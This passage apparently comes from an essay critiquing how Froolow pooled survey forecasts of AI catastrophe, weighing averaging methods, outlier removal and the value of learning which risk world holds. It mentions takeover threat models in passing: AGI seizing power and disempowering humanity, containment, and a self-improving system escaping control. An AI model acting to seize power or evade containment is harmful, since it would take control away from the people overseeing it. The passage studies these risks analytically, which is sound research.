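The survey also asked respondents for the overall risk directly, and those answers are the closest thing it has to forecasts of the catastrophe itself. Their geometric mean of odds is 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from the individual totals. So the geometric mean gives a low estimate only when it is applied to totals calculated from the six steps. Froolow thought respondents were consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but the 18.7% comes from averaging each step across respondents before multiplying. Comparing 23.2% with 2.3% suggests that many people's direct answers didn't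 match their own six steps. They may not have assumed that all the earlier steps had happened, as the questions required, or they may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

### Removing the extreme answers

The geometric mean of odds also depends heavily on a few respondents. A commenter pointed out that when Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated nuclear risk, it dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each component. The case for dropping extreme answers seemed stronger for an open survey, where some people might have answered carelessly or had little practice with probabilities. Mixing different respondents' answers could also increase the influence of a few people, because someone who gives extreme answers at three steps can affect about three times as many synthetic estimates as someone who does so at one.

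Froolow tried removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, about four people at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The totals were still lopsided, but far fewer were extremely low. He said he didn't know enough about AI to judge whether removing those answers was reasonable, and called the result an important limitation he had overlooked. Sevilla had advised excluding poorly calibrated outliers where possible before taking the geometric mean. Without a track record, though, nobody can tell whether the people who gave the lowest answers were careless or right.

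### Rheingans-Yoo's compromise

Rheingans-Yoo proposes pooling people's forecasts by the geometric mean of odds, then acting on the arithmetic mean of the uncertain belief that results. He pooled each step separately, but the same idea works with totals.

Suppose we pool the individual totals to get 2.3%, but think the true odds are equally likely to be ten times lower, about the same, or ten times higher. The three possible risks are then 0.2%, 2.3% and 19%, and we should act on their mean, 7.2%. If we are more confident in the pooled figure and use a factor of five instead, the mean is 4.4%. The survey gives no basis for choosing between these factors, but the more we doubt a low pooled estimate, the higher the risk we should act on.

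## Froolow's reply: the spread of possible risks matters more than any average

Froolow didn't strongly defend the 1.6% figure. In his discussion with Rheingans-Yoo, he agreed that the choice between the two averages determines whether the essay should change anyone's betting odds, and said he knew of no principled reason to prefer either. He thought that if all he had found was a new way of averaging, his argument would be little better than "mathematical sophistry". He wanted to defend the spread of the 5,000 synthetic estimates instead. His main objection to the Future Fund was that it relied too much on single figures of any kind.

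Froolow cared about the spread because a funder who hears that the risk is about 10% will prepare for a medium-sized risk. If the risk is actually either tiny or enormous, those preparations will be excessive or inadequate. He was used to this problem from health economics, where the best estimate from a trial may be that a cancer drug is 50% better than its rivals, even though the trial doesn't rule out that it is no better, or even worse.

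The essay illustrates the point with a clothes shop. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, because some people have one or none. A shopkeeper who orders trousers with 1.97 legs to match the average won't sell any.

The trousers example is a poor guide to probabilities, though. Nobody has 1.97 legs, and trousers that almost fit are useless, so the shopkeeper should stock the most common size. But a probability can be exactly right for a decision even when it isn't the risk in any possible world, like the 25% in Rheingans-Yoo's button bet. Rheingans-Yoo couldn't think of a version of the trousers example that averaged probabilities. Linch also agreed with Froolow about distributions in general, but doubted that distributions of probabilities should be treated like distributions of quantities.

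### The house with faulty wiring

Froolow gave a better example in reply to a commenter who had argued that probabilities of probabilities always reduce to a single probability, the expected risk, and couldn't see what the extra layer added.

Froolow answered the commenter with an analogy in which you buy a house in an area where some houses have faulty wiring. As far as you know, yours has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, so you consider buying expensive insurance. Then a builder tells you that all the bad wiring was done by one electrician, Smith. Houses Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. If Smith wired your house, you should sell or rewire it, and if not, you can skip the insurance, so you should first find out who did the wiring.

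If the average risk is 10%, the probability s that Smith wired your house must satisfy 0.5s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.1, so s is about 18%. Froolow didn't include costs, but suppose that a fire costs 100, that rewiring costs 20 and removes the risk, and that you only care about the coming year.

If you can't find out who did the wiring, your expected loss from fire is 10. That is less than the cost of rewiring, so you don't rewire. You would make the same choice if every house in the area had a risk of exactly 10%, so you only need to know the average risk.

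Now suppose you can find out. There is an 18% chance that the answer is Smith. In that case you spend 20 on rewiring to avoid an expected loss of 50, a net gain of 30. Otherwise you do nothing, as before. The information is therefore worth about 0.184 × 30, or 5.5, an amount you couldn't calculate from the 10% figure alone.

The spread also matters if a precaution works better in some houses than in others. More than nine tenths of the expected fires are in houses that Smith wired. A device that prevents every fire in the other houses but none in Smith's lowers your risk only from 10% to 9.2%. A device that prevents half of the fires in Smith's houses and none elsewhere lowers it to 5.4%.

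The spread also affects what you should conclude from experience. If your house catches fire in the first year, Smith probably did the wiring, and the risk for the next year rises to 46%. If it doesn't, the risk falls to 6%. If you knew the risk was 10%, it would stay at 10% either way.

So if losses are proportional to the probability and you can't learn anything before you act, the mean is all you need to choose. The spread matters when you can learn more first, or when an action works better in some possible worlds than in others. Froolow was right that these situations are common. But every calculation here uses the arithmetic mean, both within each kind of house and across them, so the example doesn't support the 1.6% figure.

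### Froolow's advice to funders

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow advises funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and to have a plan for each until they know. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up many of the economic benefits of AGI to keep control of it. In a low-risk world, we could treat AGI as we treat natural pandemics, mostly trusting people to behave sensibly and committing huge resources if something goes wrong. He thinks that knowing which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

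About half of the survey's worlds have a risk below 3%. Since the overall mean is 9.65%, the other half must average between 16% and 20%. If we take these worlds literally, finding out which half we are in would either cut the expected risk by more than two thirds or nearly double it.

Knowing how high the risk is helps a funder only if it could change their decision. Froolow also argued that many cheap ways of reducing the risk are worth paying for whether it is 1% or 10%, so a funder considering them doesn't need to know which it is. The information is valuable for expensive measures, such as a long delay to AGI, that make sense only if the risk is high.

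To find out what to investigate, Froolow compared the worlds with a risk below 3% with those above 35%. Two steps separated them best: whether somebody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task, and whether an AGI that has begun to seize power can go on to disempower humanity. He recommended studying the latter, which is about containment. (The contest version of the essay instead names the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign.)

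Froolow's model covers only loss of control and leaves out deliberate misuse, so the term "low-risk" is misleading. A world where somebody will almost certainly use AGI to destroy humanity on purpose counts as low-risk, but it shouldn't be treated like a world with an ordinary pandemic risk.

Rheingans-Yoo replied, based on information that wasn't public, that the Future Fund already made heavy use of distributions in its cost-benefit estimates. He saw little disagreement between Froolow and the judges on this point, and so no reason for them to change their probabilities. Froolow was pleased to hear this, but still thought that, compared with what others had published, his argument about the spread should redirect more money than lowering the mean to 1.6% would.

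### Many ways to split the same risk

Rheingans-Yoo's main objection was that we can divide a single risk into worlds in any number of ways. Suppose you get an urn at random, then draw a ball from it, and your overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. Half the urns could have a risk of 9.9% and half 10.1%, or half could have 1% and half 19%, or about nine in ten could have almost 0% and the rest almost 100%.

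The value of information depends heavily on the choice of split. The table uses the costs from the house example, where a disaster costs 100 and you can pay 20 to rule it out.

| Possible risks (overall risk 10%) | Value of learning which one you face |
|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 0 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 0 |
| 1% (82% likely) or 50% (18% likely) | 5.5 |
| 0.1% (90% likely) or 99.1% (10% likely) | 7.9 |
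| 0% (90% likely) or 100% (10% likely) | 8.0 |

Paying 20 is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%, so learning that it is 19% rather than 1% wouldn't change what you do. The last row is the value of knowing in advance whether the disaster will happen. We could describe any uncertain event that way, but doing so helps only if we have some way to find out.

The split also affects how much good an intervention seems to do. If each urn is almost entirely safe or almost entirely dangerous, the choice of urn nearly settles the result, so interfering with the draw achieves little, while influencing which urn you get can achieve a great deal. Rheingans-Yoo concluded that we should divide the possibilities according to things we can't control, work out what an action would do in each case, and then combine the results.

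It isn't clear that the survey divides possible worlds this way. Rheingans-Yoo imagined that a quarter of experts put the alignment step at about 0% and the rest put it at about 100%. These answers could mean that alignment is either easy or hopeless, and that nothing we do will change which. But the experts might instead disagree about who will be able to build AGI. Large companies with alignment teams might find the problem easy, while small groups without them would almost certainly fail. In that case, restricting access to the technology could move us from the dangerous world to the safe one. The survey answers would be the same in both cases, so a large share of low-risk worlds doesn't show that work on reducing the risk has little value.

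Froolow didn't respond to this objection. I think it is the most serious problem for his advice, because a funder can't plan for two kinds of world without knowing what makes them different.

### Two people who both answer 50%

Another commenter noted that two survey respondents could both answer 50% for different reasons. One is certain that a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. The commenter suspected that most people's real views were closer to the second respondent's, but Froolow's method would give the same results for either kind of respondent.

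The simulation measures how much people disagree with each other and misses any uncertainty they share. Suppose all 42 people had answered 50% at each of the six steps. Every synthetic estimate would then be 1 in 64, with no spread. But if they had answered 50% because they thought 1% and 99% were equally likely at each step, independently of the other steps, they would believe that the risk was about 94% in one world out of 64 and below 1% in all the others. The mean would still be 1 in 64.

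The spread of possible risks also affects how much good more safety work might do. In a separate exchange, a commenter suggested that extra effort may achieve little if the risk is either 1% or 99%, because one case is already nearly safe and the other is nearly hopeless. If the probability of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, a little more effort reduces the risk by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk. That product is 0.25 when the risk is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. The same small increase in effort would therefore reduce the risk about 25 times as much in the coin-toss respondent's world as in either of the worlds the torn respondent considers possible.

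Froolow didn't reply to the comment about the two respondents, but he partly concedes the point in the essay. He deliberately didn't ask respondents for distributions, because he planned to generate them from the spread of answers. Some respondents told him they couldn't answer accurately without giving one, for example because they thought the true value was either high or low and unlikely to be in between. He accepted that estimating how much an intervention would reduce the risk needs "a totally different model".

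### What "risk in a world" means

The wiring example prompted a more philosophical objection, which Froolow also left unanswered. A commenter doubted that houses or AGI have objective chances, meaning chances that don't depend on what anyone believes. A coin has an objective chance of landing heads, so it makes sense to be unsure whether it is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. Some philosophers think that only quantum events have objective chances. If houses don't have them, learning about Smith is just more evidence about whether your house will burn down, and you should combine it with everything else you know into a single probability.

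Froolow doesn't need objective chances to answer this. We can define the risk in a world as the probability we would assign to the catastrophe if we learned a particular fact. In the house example, the fact is who did the wiring, and 50% and 1% are the probabilities we would assign after finding out. As another commenter put it, probabilities of probabilities make sense if you specify what they are over.

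The survey doesn't specify what we would have to discover about AGI to learn how high the risk is. A synthetic estimate of 2%, for example, combines six answers from up to six people, and no obvious fact about AGI would show that the risk was 2%. Froolow's suggestion to study containment is a step towards identifying such a fact. But he would need to show how the risk changes with particular findings about containment, which he can't do from a spread of opinions.

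### Possibilities outside the model

All of Froolow's worlds have the same six steps. In his promised follow-up essay on the model's structure, he fixed the probability of each step at its mean, which gave a starting estimate of 9.8%, almost the same figure his critics had defended. He then treated the future as a race between an AI catastrophe, other disasters and a solution to alignment, which lowered the estimate to 6.7%.

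Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that we can only give a probability of AI catastrophe that depends on assumptions about possibilities we haven't thought of. Commenting on work by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Grossi considers a model in which humanity is destroyed only if four layers of protection all fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Adding a fifth layer for unknown ways of surviving, also with a 50% chance of failing, lowers the risk to about 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.4%. We have no idea how many unknown ways there are, so Grossi thinks neither a single number nor a range has a sensible basis.

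This is as much a problem for Froolow's distribution as for any average, since the share of worlds below 3% also depends on the list of steps being complete. It doesn't show that the true risk is lower, because there may also be unknown ways for things to go wrong. A funder still has to decide, and turning down a project that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 3% means acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if no one writes down a number.

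Grossi also points out that our response to a risk can change it, so a plan made for a high-risk world could make that world riskier. Suppose a serious accident leads governments to restrict AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then understand the system less well than if the research had continued, and might find it harder to control.
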